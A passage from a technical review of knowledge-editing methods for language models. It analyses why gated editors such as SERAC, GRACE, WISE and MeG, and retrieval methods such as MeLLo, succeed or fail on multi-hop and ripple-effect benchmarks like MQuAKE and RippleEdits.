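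The two editors also differ in more than how readily their gates open. Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, provide a cleaner comparison by varying the threshold of a single gate. Their editor, MeG, trains a small classifier to assign each edited question to one of ten arbitrary categories. The classifier tends to be confident about questions that resemble those it learned and unsure about others. MeG measures this uncertainty as entropy:

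H = −Σₖ Pₖ log Pₖ

where Pₖ is the probability the classifier gives to category k. The gate opens if H is below a threshold, so here a higher threshold makes the gate looser.

With 1,024 ZsRE edits on Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.3 increased success on paraphrases from 78.7 to 82.1 per cent but reduced locality from 92.1 to 81.2 per cent. About three points of locality were lost for each point gained on paraphrases. Multi-hop questions resemble the edits less than paraphrases do, so raising the threshold enough to admit them would probably reduce locality even more.

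### Six kinds of test for ripple effects

An edit can affect more than multi-hop questions. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) define an edit's severity as the number of facts in its ripple effect. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, since it also changes the Colosseum's country and many other facts. Because a ripple effect can be very large, their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests only facts within two hops of the edited subject or object.

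Their main example adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. A person can have several siblings, so this edit adds an object without replacing one. For an edit with subject s, relation r and new object o*, they define six criteria:

- **Logical generalization** covers facts that follow from a rule about a relation. Siblinghood is symmetric, so Prince also becomes a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe.
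- **Compositionality I** covers chains that begin with the edited fact. If (o*, r′, z*) is true, following r and then r′ from s should now lead to z*. The professions of Prince's siblings, for example, now include Carminowe's.
- **Compositionality II** covers chains that end with the edited fact. If (s′, r′, s) is true, following r′ and then r from s′ should now lead to o*. Carminowe is therefore also a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
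- **Subject aliasing** requires the edit to hold under the subject's other names, such as Prince Roger Nelson.
- **Preservation** requires the other objects of the same relation to remain. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- **Relation specificity** requires facts about the subject to stay the same if the edit has no bearing on them. Prince still has the same mother.

Cohen and colleagues tested three weight editors and a method that places the edit in the prompt, but no editor with a gate. The table is therefore an analysis based on their definitions, and its last column is a prediction about gates that rely on similarity.

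| Criterion | Does the question name the edited subject? | Should the gate fire? | What a similarity gate will probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Sometimes; a reversed question names the new object instead | Yes | Often miss, especially if its key omits the new object |
| Compositionality I | Yes | Yes | Fire only if the threshold is fairly loose |
| Compositionality II | No | Yes | Miss |
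| Subject aliasing | Yes, by another name | Yes | Fire if its encoder links the two names |
| Preservation | Yes | No | Fire |
| Relation specificity | Yes | No | Fire if the threshold is loose |

The presence of the edited subject in a question is a poor guide to whether the gate should fire. Compositionality II questions depend on the edit without naming its subject, and they make up about a fifth of the tests for recent facts in RippleEdits. Preservation questions don't depend on the edit, but they are likely to trigger a similarity gate because they use the edited subject and relation and even name the new object. For example, if the question is to name a sibling of Prince other than Nicholas Carminowe and the gate fires, an editor that outputs its stored answer would wrongly give Nicholas Carminowe.

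The *WALL-E* case includes both forms of compositionality. The creator edit is at the start of the chain, so the question names its subject. The headquarters edit is at the end, so the question doesn't name its subject, and this makes the edit much harder to find.

Checking the relation as well as the subject, as INLAY does, should prevent many false fires under relation specificity, but it would also withhold the edit from some questions that need it. If an edit changes someone's mother, the person's aunts and siblings may change too, while their employer doesn't. Questions about the aunts, siblings and employer all name the same subject and ask about a relation other than the edited one. To separate the questions that need the edit from those that don't, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand which relations depend on which others.

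Even these lists don't settle every case. One rule used to generate the tests gives a person the same mother as their sibling. Applied to the edit about Prince, this rule would give him Nicholas Carminowe's mother, but the example for relation specificity keeps his mother the same. A gate cannot learn a consistent boundary from examples that follow both rules.

### Training a gate on multi-hop questions

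SERAC's training data included no questions that needed a second fact, so its gate may lack suitable training. Wan and colleagues tested a similar explanation with MeG.

MeG adds one neuron to a layer of the base model and generates new weights for that neuron whenever a question arrives. It answers a question in four steps:

1. An encoder, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, turns the question into an embedding.
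2. The small classifier processes the embedding, and the gate opens if the entropy is low enough.
3. If the gate opens, a diffusion model, the type of network often used to generate images, produces the neuron's weights from the embedding. Otherwise the weights are zero.
4. The base model answers with the neuron in place.

The encoder determines which questions MeG treats as alike. Wan and colleagues normally train it on pairs consisting of a reworded question qᵢ and the original version fᵢ, by minimizing

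L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(sim(qᵢ, fᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(qᵢ, fⱼ)/τ)]

where B is the number of pairs in a training batch, sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss falls when a reworded question is closer to its own original than to the other originals in the batch.

For MeG's multi-hop experiment, the encoder was trained on about 2,000 cases from MQuAKE's counterfactual dataset to place multi-hop questions near the facts in their chains. The edits came from a separate 1,024 cases. The diffusion model learned only from the component facts of those cases, so MeG had to reach the edits from multi-hop questions it had not been trained on.

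With Phi-2 as the base model, MeG gave the new object for 98.2 per cent of the edits and answered 41.4 per cent of the multi-hop cases correctly. MALMEN, a weight editor that uses a trained network to produce its updates, answered 5.7 per cent of the multi-hop cases correctly, and MEMIT answered 0.1 per cent. MeG's result suggests that a gate can sometimes match a multi-hop question to an edit.

MeG still failed most of the multi-hop cases, and missing facts explain few of the failures. It recalled every component fact in 96.9 per cent of cases, so in at least 55 per cent of cases it could answer each single-fact question but not the multi-hop question. The cause could be the encoder, the gate, the generated weights or Phi-2's reasoning, and the published scores do not distinguish between them. Wan and colleagues also report no multi-hop result for an encoder trained only on paraphrases,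 so the contribution of the new training is unknown.

The test favoured MeG in two ways. It used MQuAKE's usual scoring, which counts a case as correct if the model answers any of its three questions correctly. More importantly, a single neuron covered all the component facts in each case. If a question about *WALL-E* landed near the creator edit, which names the film, it would retrieve a neuron also fitted to the Glasgow edit. An ordinary memory of corrections does not group its edits this way.

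MQuAKE's counterfactual dataset uses only 37 relations, so the training and test questions share many patterns that an encoder can still learn from training. For example, it can learn that a question about the employer of a film's creator depends on who created the film, and that a question about a headquarters may depend on an edit to a headquarters. It can also learn stable background facts, such as where James Watt worked.

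How far this learning extends depends on the training data. Chen and colleagues trained SERAC on one subject area at a time and found that it did best on questions from the same area. It did much worse on dependent questions than after training on all of UniEdit. The narrower training sets were also smaller, and SERAC's answering network was trained on them too, so the drop cannot be attributed to the gate's narrow training alone.

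Training the encoder beforehand cannot account for which edits will be in the memory later. Suppose the memory already holds the Glasgow edit and another that moves Pixar's headquarters to Oslo. Before anyone adds the edit about *WALL-E*'s creator, answering the question requires the Pixar edit, and the answer is Oslo. Afterwards, it requires the Glasgow edit, and the answer is Beijing. But the encoder embeds the question and each edit separately, so adding the creator edit changes none of the existing embeddings. The same headquarters edit is therefore closer to the question both before and after, and the ranking must be wrong in one of the two cases.

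Cross-attention does not solve this if the gate processes the question with only one edit at a time, because it never processes the creator edit and the Glasgow edit together. The editor could return both headquarters edits and let the base model choose, which would be reasonable with two candidates but not with several hundred. It could also retrain the gate whenever the memory changes, but producing the right training examples would first require working out what the new edit implies for every edit already stored.

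To choose the Glasgow edit for the right reason, an editor has to apply the creator edit, find out where James Watt worked, and then search the memory again. *PokeMQA* (2023) does not require the gate to do all this at once. It defines an edit's scope by the single-fact question the edit answers, and excludes the original multi-hop question from that scope.

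## What the benchmarks found for weight editors and for gated editors

If gates mostly compare wording, gated editors should do well on paraphrases of an edit and badly on questions that depend on it through other facts. The best-known failures on such questions are poor evidence for this because they come from weight editors, which have no gate. Tests of gated editors are scarcer and harder to interpret, because most give one score for dependent questions, which drops whether the gate stays shut or the answering component fails after it opens.

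### How Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues began with 37 common relations in Wikidata and the entities that Wikipedia articles link to most often. They sampled chains of two, three or four facts from this part of the database, following rules meant to keep the questions natural, such as excluding chains that looped back on themselves or used the same relation twice. They then asked GPT-J for each fact separately and discarded any chain containing a fact it could not supply.

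Each case in the counterfactual set replaces the object of one or more facts in a chain with another object of the same kind, then follows the chain onward from there. The set includes only cases where the new chain leads to a different answer and GPT-J could reproduce the unedited facts along the way. It has 9,218 cases: 4,879 with two hops, 2,535 with three and 1,804 with four.

The set of real changes has 1,868 cases, and all but two have two or three hops. Most differences between the two copies of Wikidata were changes in how the database classifies things, such as relabelling the *Encyclopédie* from an encyclopedia to a written work. Zhong and colleagues therefore used only the six relations whose changes were most likely to reflect real events.

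Multi-hop accuracy is a generous measure because it counts a case as correct when the model answers any one of its three phrasings correctly. A model that scores 40.5 per cent may be answering as few as 13.5 per cent of the individual questions correctly, if it never gets more than one phrasing of a case right.

### Weight editors on MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues tested four weight-editing methods on a subset of 3,000 counterfactual cases, which they corrected in 2024 because some of the edits conflicted. The results below are percentages for GPT-J with one case's edits applied at a time. For the last column, they prompted the model to write out its reasoning.

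| Editor | Recalls the edits | Recalls every fact in the chain | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2 per cent of the edits and could state every fact in the new chain in 91.3 per cent of cases, but its multi-hop accuracy fell from 40.5 to 7.0 per cent. With the same editor, the multi-hop accuracy of Vicuna-7B, the other model tested, fell from 30.2 to 4.9 per cent.

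The first row gives the unedited model's score on the original chains and answers. GPT-J could recall every fact in those chains but still answered only two-fifths of the cases correctly, so even a perfect edit would probably have left its score well below 100. The drop of 33.5 points is therefore more informative than the score after editing.

Accuracy fell sharply on longer chains. With written reasoning, ROME reached 37.3 per cent on two-hop cases, against 39.5 for the unedited model, but only 10.0 per cent on three hops and 7.7 on four. Making more edits at once also lowered accuracy. MEMIT's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 11.8 to 5.4 per cent when it inserted the edits for all 3,000 cases together.

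Edits based on real changes showed the same gap between recalling a fact and using it. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT recalled every edit, but both scored 0.3 per cent on the multi-hop questions. With written reasoning, ROME scored 11.3 per cent and MEMIT 4.8 per cent. MEND did much better, scoring 38.2 per cent with written reasoning, compared with 46.8 per cent before editing. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be particularly good at editing relations such as head of state.

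A weight editor's change is present whenever the model answers, so none of these failures is a missed edit in the sense used here. Most of the edits had also succeeded. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editors hard-code a fact without connecting it to the rest of the model's knowledge. The results show that multi-hop questions are hard for edited models, which is a reason to test gated editors on them, but they don't test gates. The one memory-based editor in the paper, MeLLo, did better than the weight editors by searching its memory once for each part of a question.

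### RippleEdits and the lead of in-context editing

RippleEdits covers more kinds of dependent question but shorter chains. Cohen and colleagues give its size as 5,000 edits in their abstract, though the three groups they list add up to 4,000:

- 2,000 edits concern facts that changed in Wikidata during a period of 250 days after July 2022.
- 1,000 concern random facts, sampled so as to include both obscure and well-documented subjects.
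- 1,000 concern popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the thousand most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022.

The recent edits are true. For the other two groups, Cohen and colleagues swapped in a false object of the right type. Programs then used hand-written templates and rules for 54 relations to generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit, all within two hops of the edit's subject or object. The questions cover the six criteria from the previous section. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of them by hand and found that all made sense and 98.5 per cent were grammatical.

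The evaluation scored a question only if the edit itself had succeeded and the model had answered the question correctly before the edit. On GPT-J, about a third of the questions about recent facts met the second condition. The scores therefore measure how well a model carries a successful edit over to facts it already handled correctly, which makes them higher than scores on the full set would be.

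Even so, the weight editors averaged only 38 to 66 per cent. These averages include alias questions, which nearly every editor answered well. MEND, ROME and MEMIT scored between 13.6 and 39.1 per cent on GPT-2 for logical generalization and the two kinds of compositionality.

Putting the edit in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", gave the best results. Averaged over the three groups of edits, this method beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and by 29 points on LLaMA (7 billion parameters). The table gives this method's scores on GPT-3, in percentages.

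| Criterion | Recent facts | Random facts | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 33.3 | 69.0 | 31.0 |
| Compositionality I | 100 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Compositionality II | 91.3 | 89.7 | 65.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 73.1 | 100 | 83.8 |
| Average | 82.8 | 90.3 | 77.7 |

GPT-3 could usually follow a two-hop chain through an edit in its prompt, even when the question did not name the edited subject. It did much worse on facts that follow from a rule, such as the rule that sibling relationships are symmetric, partly because it often declined to answer. In a sample of 100 answers to such questions, GPT-3 abstained 49 times and LLaMA 28 times.

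In-context editing has no gate in this test because the prompt always contains the one relevant edit, so its scores are a rough guide to what a gated editor could achieve if its gate never missed and the base model wrote the answers.

### SERAC and the 57.8 per cent score

Yao and colleagues tested editors on GPT-J with questions one step beyond an edit. SERAC answered 5.5 per cent correctly, while the weight editors ROME and MEMIT answered 50.9 and 52.7 per cent.

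SERAC's answering model had 162 million parameters, less than a thirtieth of GPT-J's size. Yao and colleagues had checked that GPT-J could produce the linking facts, accepting a fact if the right object was among its ten most likely predictions. That check did not ensure that the smaller model could produce them too, so it could have failed on many of these questions even with the right edit.

That explanation works less well for questions that call the subject by another name, where SERAC scored 17.8 per cent. For example, one question asks in what living being PRDM16 can be found, and another asks the same about "PR domain containing 16". Both have the new object as their answer, so neither requires a further fact. The small model gave the new object for 90 per cent of ordinary paraphrases, so the gate is the more likely cause of the failures on aliases. However, the score does not rule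 out that the small model failed to connect the two names.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a much higher portability score for SERAC in *EasyEdit*, a software library for running and comparing editors. They again used ZsRE edits, with LLaMA-2-7B as the base model. Their results below are percentages and exclude one editor that mostly failed to make the edits.

| Editor | Success on the edit | Success on paraphrases | Portability |
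|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 56.94 | 52.02 | 51.03 |
| SERAC | 99.49 | 99.13 | 57.82 |
| IKE | 100.00 | 99.98 | 67.56 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 56.95 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 57.47 |
| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 60.64 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 56.87 |

SERAC got more than half of the dependent questions right, only slightly more than GRACE, which scored 56.87. GRACE missed nearly every paraphrase, and a gate that misses paraphrases is unlikely to open for questions further from the edit. GRACE's score is therefore probably close to the unedited model's, which the EasyEdit comparison does not include. If so, SERAC improved on the unedited model by about one point.

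An unedited model can score well above zero on ZsRE because some edits state facts it already knows. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured 37.5 per cent for unedited LLaMA-2-7B on the edits themselves. Giving credit for each correct token can raise the score further, since a partly correct name then earns part of the mark. EasyEdit defines portability as average accuracy on related questions, which does not specify how partial matches are scored. Wang and colleagues thank a user for pointing out a problem with the portability evaluation for LLaMA-2-7B.

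GRACE's paraphrase score is odd for the same reason. When its gate stays shut, the unedited model answers, and that model scored 36 per cent on ZsRE paraphrases in the tests of WISE described earlier. A score of 0.43 per cent implies either that the scoring was stricter or that 0.43 is a fraction printed among percentages. Either way, GRACE's gate seldom helped with paraphrases.

Wang and colleagues attribute SERAC's poor portability to its answering model, which they consider too small to recall many related facts. On this account, the gate opens but the answering model cannot reason from the edited fact. Their results fit a closed gate at least as well. If the small model had received the questions and failed, SERAC would probably score well below LLaMA-2-7B, whereas a closed gate would leave LLaMA-2-7B's score unchanged. The near-tie with GRACE suggests a closed gate but does not prove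 it, because a small model could reach the same average by getting different questions right.

### SERAC with a larger answering model

*VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested SERAC on five systems that handle images and text. Each edit changes what the system identifies in a picture, for example by making it identify a photograph of Wichita Falls as Fort Smith. Portability questions then cover facts connected to the new identity. For SERAC's answering component, *VLKEB* used the same language model as the system being edited, instead of the much smaller model SERAC had previously relied on.

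The table compares SERAC with IKE, which always puts the edit in the prompt. Image locality is the percentage of answers that stay the same after the edit, for questions about similar pictures that the edit does not concern.

| System | SERAC: paraphrases | SERAC: image locality | SERAC: portability | IKE: portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-OPT | 95.99 | 2.40 | 15.25 | 44.22 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 97.30 | 4.54 | 49.22 | 54.30 |
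| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.78 | 1.91 | 45.03 | 63.33 |
| Qwen-VL | 95.68 | 0.81 | 38.22 | 57.99 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 97.73 | 1.32 | 48.52 | 64.83 |

SERAC still trailed IKE by 5 to 29 points, so a small answering model cannot fully explain SERAC's weakness. How that model is trained also matters. SERAC trains it to give the answer an edit calls for, so even a large model may learn to repeat the edit when it should reason from it.

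Huang and colleagues explain that SERAC's classifier wrongly accepted the image locality questions because their wording was similar to that of the edits, even though the pictures showed something else. On unrelated text questions from another dataset, the same gate left nearly every answer unchanged. Both results are what one would expect from a gate that relies on wording.

Portability questions are about the edited picture but ask for something new, such as which country a footballer plays in. SERAC may have failed on these questions because its gate rejected them for their wording, or because the gate accepted them and the answering component then got them wrong. VLKEB's portability score combines both kinds of failure, and the scores for unrelated questions do not show how often each occurred.

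### GRACE on rewordings and new pictures

A newer test shows GRACE's narrow gate more clearly. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of 1,090 things that models often fail to recognize, including regional dishes and musical instruments. They edited three models to correct about 800 to 870 recognition errors in each, one at a time.

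GRACE gave the right name for 98.7 to 100 per cent of the edited questions. When Nikandrou and colleagues reworded the question but kept the picture, it did so for only 2.0 to 2.9 per cent. When they kept the question but used a different picture of the same kind of thing, the figure was 4.6 to 9.9 per cent. They attribute the low scores to GRACE's narrow matching of activations.

They also asked questions that require recognizing something and knowing another fact about it. For example, a model shown a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, might have to name the region where people commonly play it at weddings. The table gives the range of scores across the three models. For WISE, it uses the version whose gate was trained on unrelated text.

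| Editor | Reworded question | New picture | Picture question needing another fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 2.0–2.9 | 4.6–9.9 | 15.0–19.4 |
| WISE | 97.0–97.7 | 88.7–98.1 | 7.6–14.2 |
| IKE | 96.4–99.1 | 96.4–99.8 | 17.4–28.1 |

WISE handled rewordings and new pictures well but did not do well on the third kind of question. IKE did not do well on it either, although it had the correct name in its prompt and no gate that could fail to retrieve it. A likely reason is that the models lacked many of the background facts. Even when the question named the item and needed no picture, the three unedited models scored only 32 to 43 per cent on encyclopedic questions. MQuAKE's filter removes this problem for GPT-J, but this test has no such filter, so its low scores on dependent questions are weak evidence against gates.

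Another part of the test shows where GRACE fails. One of the methods Nikandrou and colleagues compared retrains only the module that connects the image encoder to the language model, so it cannot change answers to questions without a picture. GRACE's scores on those questions matched that method's to one decimal place for all three models. GRACE evidently left the text-only answers alone. WISE, by contrast, lowered the score on text-only questions about the items' appearance, from 15.7 to 7.2 per cent on the smallest model, so its edited weights must have affected some of those answers.

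Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench, a text-only test, from more than 6,000 factual errors that three language models had made, so each unedited model scored zero on the questions to be corrected. GRACE had the best success rate on those exact questions, but it did worse than the unedited models on reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions.

GRACE's scores could not have dropped if its gate had stayed shut, so it must have made some answers worse. The design of the questions may explain part of the drop. For example, one edit corrects OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, and "Jakub Pachocki" is a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question even when the edit applies. But the name would be the right answer to a simple rewording of the original question, so the drop on reworded questions remains unexplained.

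On questions of two to six hops, most of the seven editors in HalluEditBench, including GRACE, did no better than the unedited models and often did worse. Only in-context editing improved on them, and only marginally. The unedited models sometimes answered these questions correctly despite getting the underlying fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models had memorized the final answers. If a model has memorized an answer, giving it correctly after an edit does not show that the model used the edit, so scores need to be compared with those from before the edit.

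Singh reports even worse results for GRACE. On CounterFact, it gave the new answer to none of the edited questions on GPT-J, Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, and to about 0.6 per cent of paraphrases. Singh attributes this to stored keys rarely matching paraphrases. That cannot explain the failures on the edited questions, because each question's activation is stored as its key and should match at a distance of zero. EasyEdit and Nikandrou et al. both found success rates near 99 per cent on the original question, so a difference or fault in Singh's set-up is a more plausible cause. Singh's CounterFact scores should therefore not count as further evidence that GRACE's gate is narrow.

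### Four kinds of editor on the same 100 edits

Singh also tested several editors on the same 100 edits from RippleEdits, checking that each edit had been applied and scoring the text the models generated. In the table, propagation is the percentage of correct answers to questions the edit should affect, and preservation is the percentage for questions it should not affect. The overall score combines the two percentages.

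| Method | GPT-J: overall | GPT-J: propagation | GPT-J: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: overall | Qwen2.5-7B: propagation | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| In-context retrieval | 39.6 | 45.7 | 27.6 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| WISE | 34.3 | 47.7 | 7.3 | 14.2 | 5.1 | 32.5 |
| INLAY | 22.5 | 31.3 | 5.1 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 17.0 |
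| AlphaEdit | 14.1 | 17.0 | 8.2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| ROME | 13.1 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 10.7 |

Putting the retrieved edit in the prompt gave the best overall score on both models, as it did in Cohen and colleagues' tests. The scores are much lower than theirs, partly because Singh kept questions that the unedited model got wrong. The unedited GPT-J answered only 17 per cent of the preservation questions correctly, and Cohen and colleagues would have filtered out the rest.

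WISE failed in opposite ways on the two models. On Qwen2.5-7B, both its scores were close to the unedited model's, which suggests that its gate usually stayed shut. In Singh's CounterFact test with the same model, WISE succeeded on every edit and on 85.5 per cent of paraphrases, and changed no neighbouring facts. These results fit the previous section's argument that the gate should open for most paraphrases but hardly ever for dependent questions, although the paraphrases and the dependent questions came from different datasets.

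On GPT-J, WISE correctly answered nearly half of the questions that its edits should affect, slightly more than in-context retrieval. But preservation fell from 17.0 to 7.3 per cent, so the edits also changed answers that should have stayed the same. This is surprising, because in the CounterFact test on GPT-J, WISE succeeded on only 44.2 per cent of paraphrases and left 99.9 per cent of neighbouring facts unchanged.

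The way Singh ran WISE may be responsible. WISE accumulated edits throughout the RippleEdits test, while Singh reset the other editors after each edit. New edits can only lower WISE's threshold, so its gate may have loosened as the test went on. That would not explain why the gate appears to have stayed shut on Qwen2.5-7B. With 100 edits and one run per model, one can conclude only that WISE's performance on dependent questions varies widely with the model and the set-up.

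INLAY beat the two weight editors on both models even though it cannot reason from an edit. It can only output the stored answer, so its propagation scores presumably come from questions whose answer is the new object, such as those that use an alias or end with the edited fact. It could not name the profession of a new sibling even if its gate found the right edit. Its low preservation scores suggest that the gate also fires on questions the edit should not affect.

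### Telling a missed edit from a failed answer

The surest way to separate these problems is to record what the gate does on each question. Mitchell and colleagues did this for SERAC in 2022 and found that its gate made many more mistakes than its answering model on hard in-scope questions, but those questions needed no second fact. Singh recorded retrieval for INLAY, also on direct questions, with corrections supplied either as passages of text or as facts extracted from them. INLAY found the right stored item 98.6 per cent of the time with both, but its accuracy was 87.1 per cent with passages and 78.2 per cent with extracted facts, so retrieval cannot explain the difference.

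Comparing a gated editor with the unedited model gives indirect evidence of whether the gate opened. If their answers to dependent questions match, the gate probably stayed shut or made no difference. By this measure, GRACE missed its edits in the UniEdit tests described earlier, and WISE missed most of its edits on Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing individual answers gives stronger evidence than comparing averages, because an editor can fix some answers and spoil as many others without changing the average.

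Supplying the edit directly shows how well the answering component can answer without a gate. In-context editing does this for the base model, and its lead in most of these tests suggests that missed edits lower accuracy considerably. It does not measure this effect for SERAC or GRACE, whose answers come from a different component. To measure it, researchers would have to force the gate open on dependent questions and leave the rest of the editor unchanged. None of the tests of SERAC's portability did this, so the dispute over its small answering model remains unresolved.

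The most direct evidence for multi-hop questions comes from MeLLo. Zhong and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 as the base model and recorded how often it retrieved every edit a case needed. With one case's edits in memory, MeLLo retrieved them all in 88.1 per cent of cases but answered only 52.1 per cent correctly, so at least 36 per cent of cases failed even though every needed edit had been retrieved. With the edits for 3,000 cases in memory, it missed at least one needed edit in 40.3 per cent of cases, and at least another 28.8 per cent failed despite complete retrieval.

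Zhong and colleagues also state that MeLLo answered 73.1 per cent of the cases for which it retrieved every edit. But according to their other figures, this rate can be at most 59 per cent with one case in memory and 52 per cent with 3,000. The higher number may date from before they corrected the test set. If the lower figures are right, retrieval becomes the more common point of failure when the memory is large, but many questions would still go unanswered even with perfect retrieval.

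## Splitting the question and retrieving for each part

An editor can have the language model split a multi-hop question into subquestions that each ask for one fact, then search the stored edits for each subquestion in turn. Researchers call this decomposition. MeLLo, the editor that Zhong and colleagues introduced with MQuAKE, is the best-known example.

### Why splitting helps

In the *WALL-E* case, the first subquestion is "Who created *WALL-E*?" This nearly paraphrases the edit about the film's creator, so a similarity search should find that edit easily. With the answer, James Watt, the model can ask who employed Watt. No edit covers this, so the model answers "the University of Glasgow" from its weights. It can then ask where the University of Glasgow has its headquarters, which closely resembles the edit that moves the headquarters to Beijing.

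Each answer supplies the bridge entity that the original question left out. The search for the headquarters edit happens after the model has applied the creator edit and recalled Watt's employer. If Watt had worked in Edinburgh, the third subquestion would have named the University of Edinburgh. Comparing an edit with a subquestion therefore gives the gate the information it lacked when it compared the same edit with the whole question.

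The drawback is that a wrong answer to one subquestion puts the wrong entity into the next, so every later search is for the wrong thing. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the steps fail independently, the system answers a two-hop question correctly 81 per cent of the time and a four-hop question 66 per cent of the time.

### MeLLo's loop

MeLLo first turns each edit into a sentence with a hand-written template. Contriever, an existing retrieval model, converts these sentences into embeddings. MeLLo then answers a question as follows:

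1. The language model writes the next subquestion.
2. It gives a tentative answer from its parametric knowledge.
3. The retriever uses the subquestion to find the nearest stored edit.
4. The language model judges whether this edit contradicts the tentative answer.
5. If it does, the model takes its answer from the edit. If not, it keeps the tentative answer.
6. The model either returns to step 1 or gives the final answer.

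MeLLo needs no training. The prompt contains four worked examples of the procedure, and the model continues the pattern. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question that asks for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen.

| Subquestion | Tentative answer | Nearest edit | Answer after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | Jared Kushner |
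| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Canada |
| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | Ottawa |

The edit about Kushner keeps the edit about Seattle from affecting the answer here. Without the Kushner edit, the last subquestion would have asked for the capital of the United States, and the final answer would have been Seattle.

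Two of the three retrieved edits were irrelevant. MeLLo's retriever has no threshold, so it returns the nearest edit even when no edit in memory is relevant to the subquestion. The language model, instead of a gate, therefore has to reject irrelevant edits. This is easier for the model than for a gate that takes the whole question as input, because the model compares two short statements that should be about the same fact. But it has to do this at every hop, including those that no edit affects, and a weak model may accept an irrelevant edit or keep its old answer when the edit is relevant.

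### The results from 2023

Zhong and colleagues tested MeLLo with three base models. The table shows percentage accuracy on multi-hop questions, first with one case's edits in memory and then with the edits for every test case.

| Base model | Counterfactual, 1 case | Counterfactual, 3,000 cases | Real changes, 1 case | Real changes, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 38.9 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
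| Vicuna-7B | 38.7 | 10.0 | 84.4 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

MeLLo did far better than the weight editors described in the previous section, but its accuracy fell quickly as the memory grew. With GPT-3.5, it dropped from 52.1 to 35.3 per cent when the memory held the edits for 100 cases, and lost only another 4.4 points between 100 and 3,000. The share of cases in which MeLLo found every needed edit also fell over the same memory sizes, from 88.1 per cent to 68.5 and then to 59.7.

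The first of these retrieval figures is lower than one might expect, since a single case has at most four edits and a well-worded subquestion should rarely retrieve the wrong edit. If the memory holds only one edit, every search returns it, so nearly all the misses must come from the 1,927 cases with two or more edits. MeLLo missed at least one edit in nearly a fifth of those. When it missed an edit, the model had probably left out a subquestion or asked a different one.

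MeLLo's score of 85.5 per cent on real changes does not show that it can handle a large memory, because the memory in that test was small. According to *PokeMQA*, the 1,868 real-change cases share only 96 different edits, whereas the counterfactual cases have 2,786. Each real-change case also needs just one edit.

### Correct answers reached the wrong way

Multi-hop accuracy measures only whether the final answer is correct, and a model can get that right without following the chain. *PokeMQA* gives an example in which MeLLo, running on GPT-3.5, had to name the head of state of the country that the band Buckcherry comes from. The model generated a subquestion about the band's country and tentatively answered "United States of America". The retriever returned an edit naming Joe Biden as the American head of state. The model correctly found no contradiction, but then recorded "Joe Biden" as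 the answer to the subquestion about the country and repeated it as the final answer. That answer was scored as correct, although the model never generated a subquestion about the head of state.

Hop-wise accuracy excludes such cases. It counts a case only when the model's intermediate answers match, in order, every entity in the correct post-edit chain ⟨s₁, o₁*, …, oₙ*⟩. *PokeMQA* applied this measure to MeLLo on the real-change set, with LLaMA-2-7B as the base model and one case's edit in memory. MeLLo gave the correct final answer in 97.7 per cent of cases, but its hop-wise accuracy was 0.2 per cent.

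This is probably because a memory with one edit returns that edit for every subquestion. When the edited fact is the last in the chain, its object is also the final answer, so the model only has to copy it. With all 96 edits in memory, copying the retrieved edit worked less often, and accuracy fell to 62.6 per cent. GPT-3.5 took fewer shortcuts, but with one edit in memory its hop-wise accuracy on the same set was only 52.8 per cent, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 88.1 per cent. MeLLo's 91.1 per cent in the original tests probably includes many answers copied this way.

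Hop-wise accuracy applies only to editors that write out each intermediate answer, and it marks a case wrong if the model skips a step it could have answered correctly.

### PokeMQA: a trained gate for subquestions

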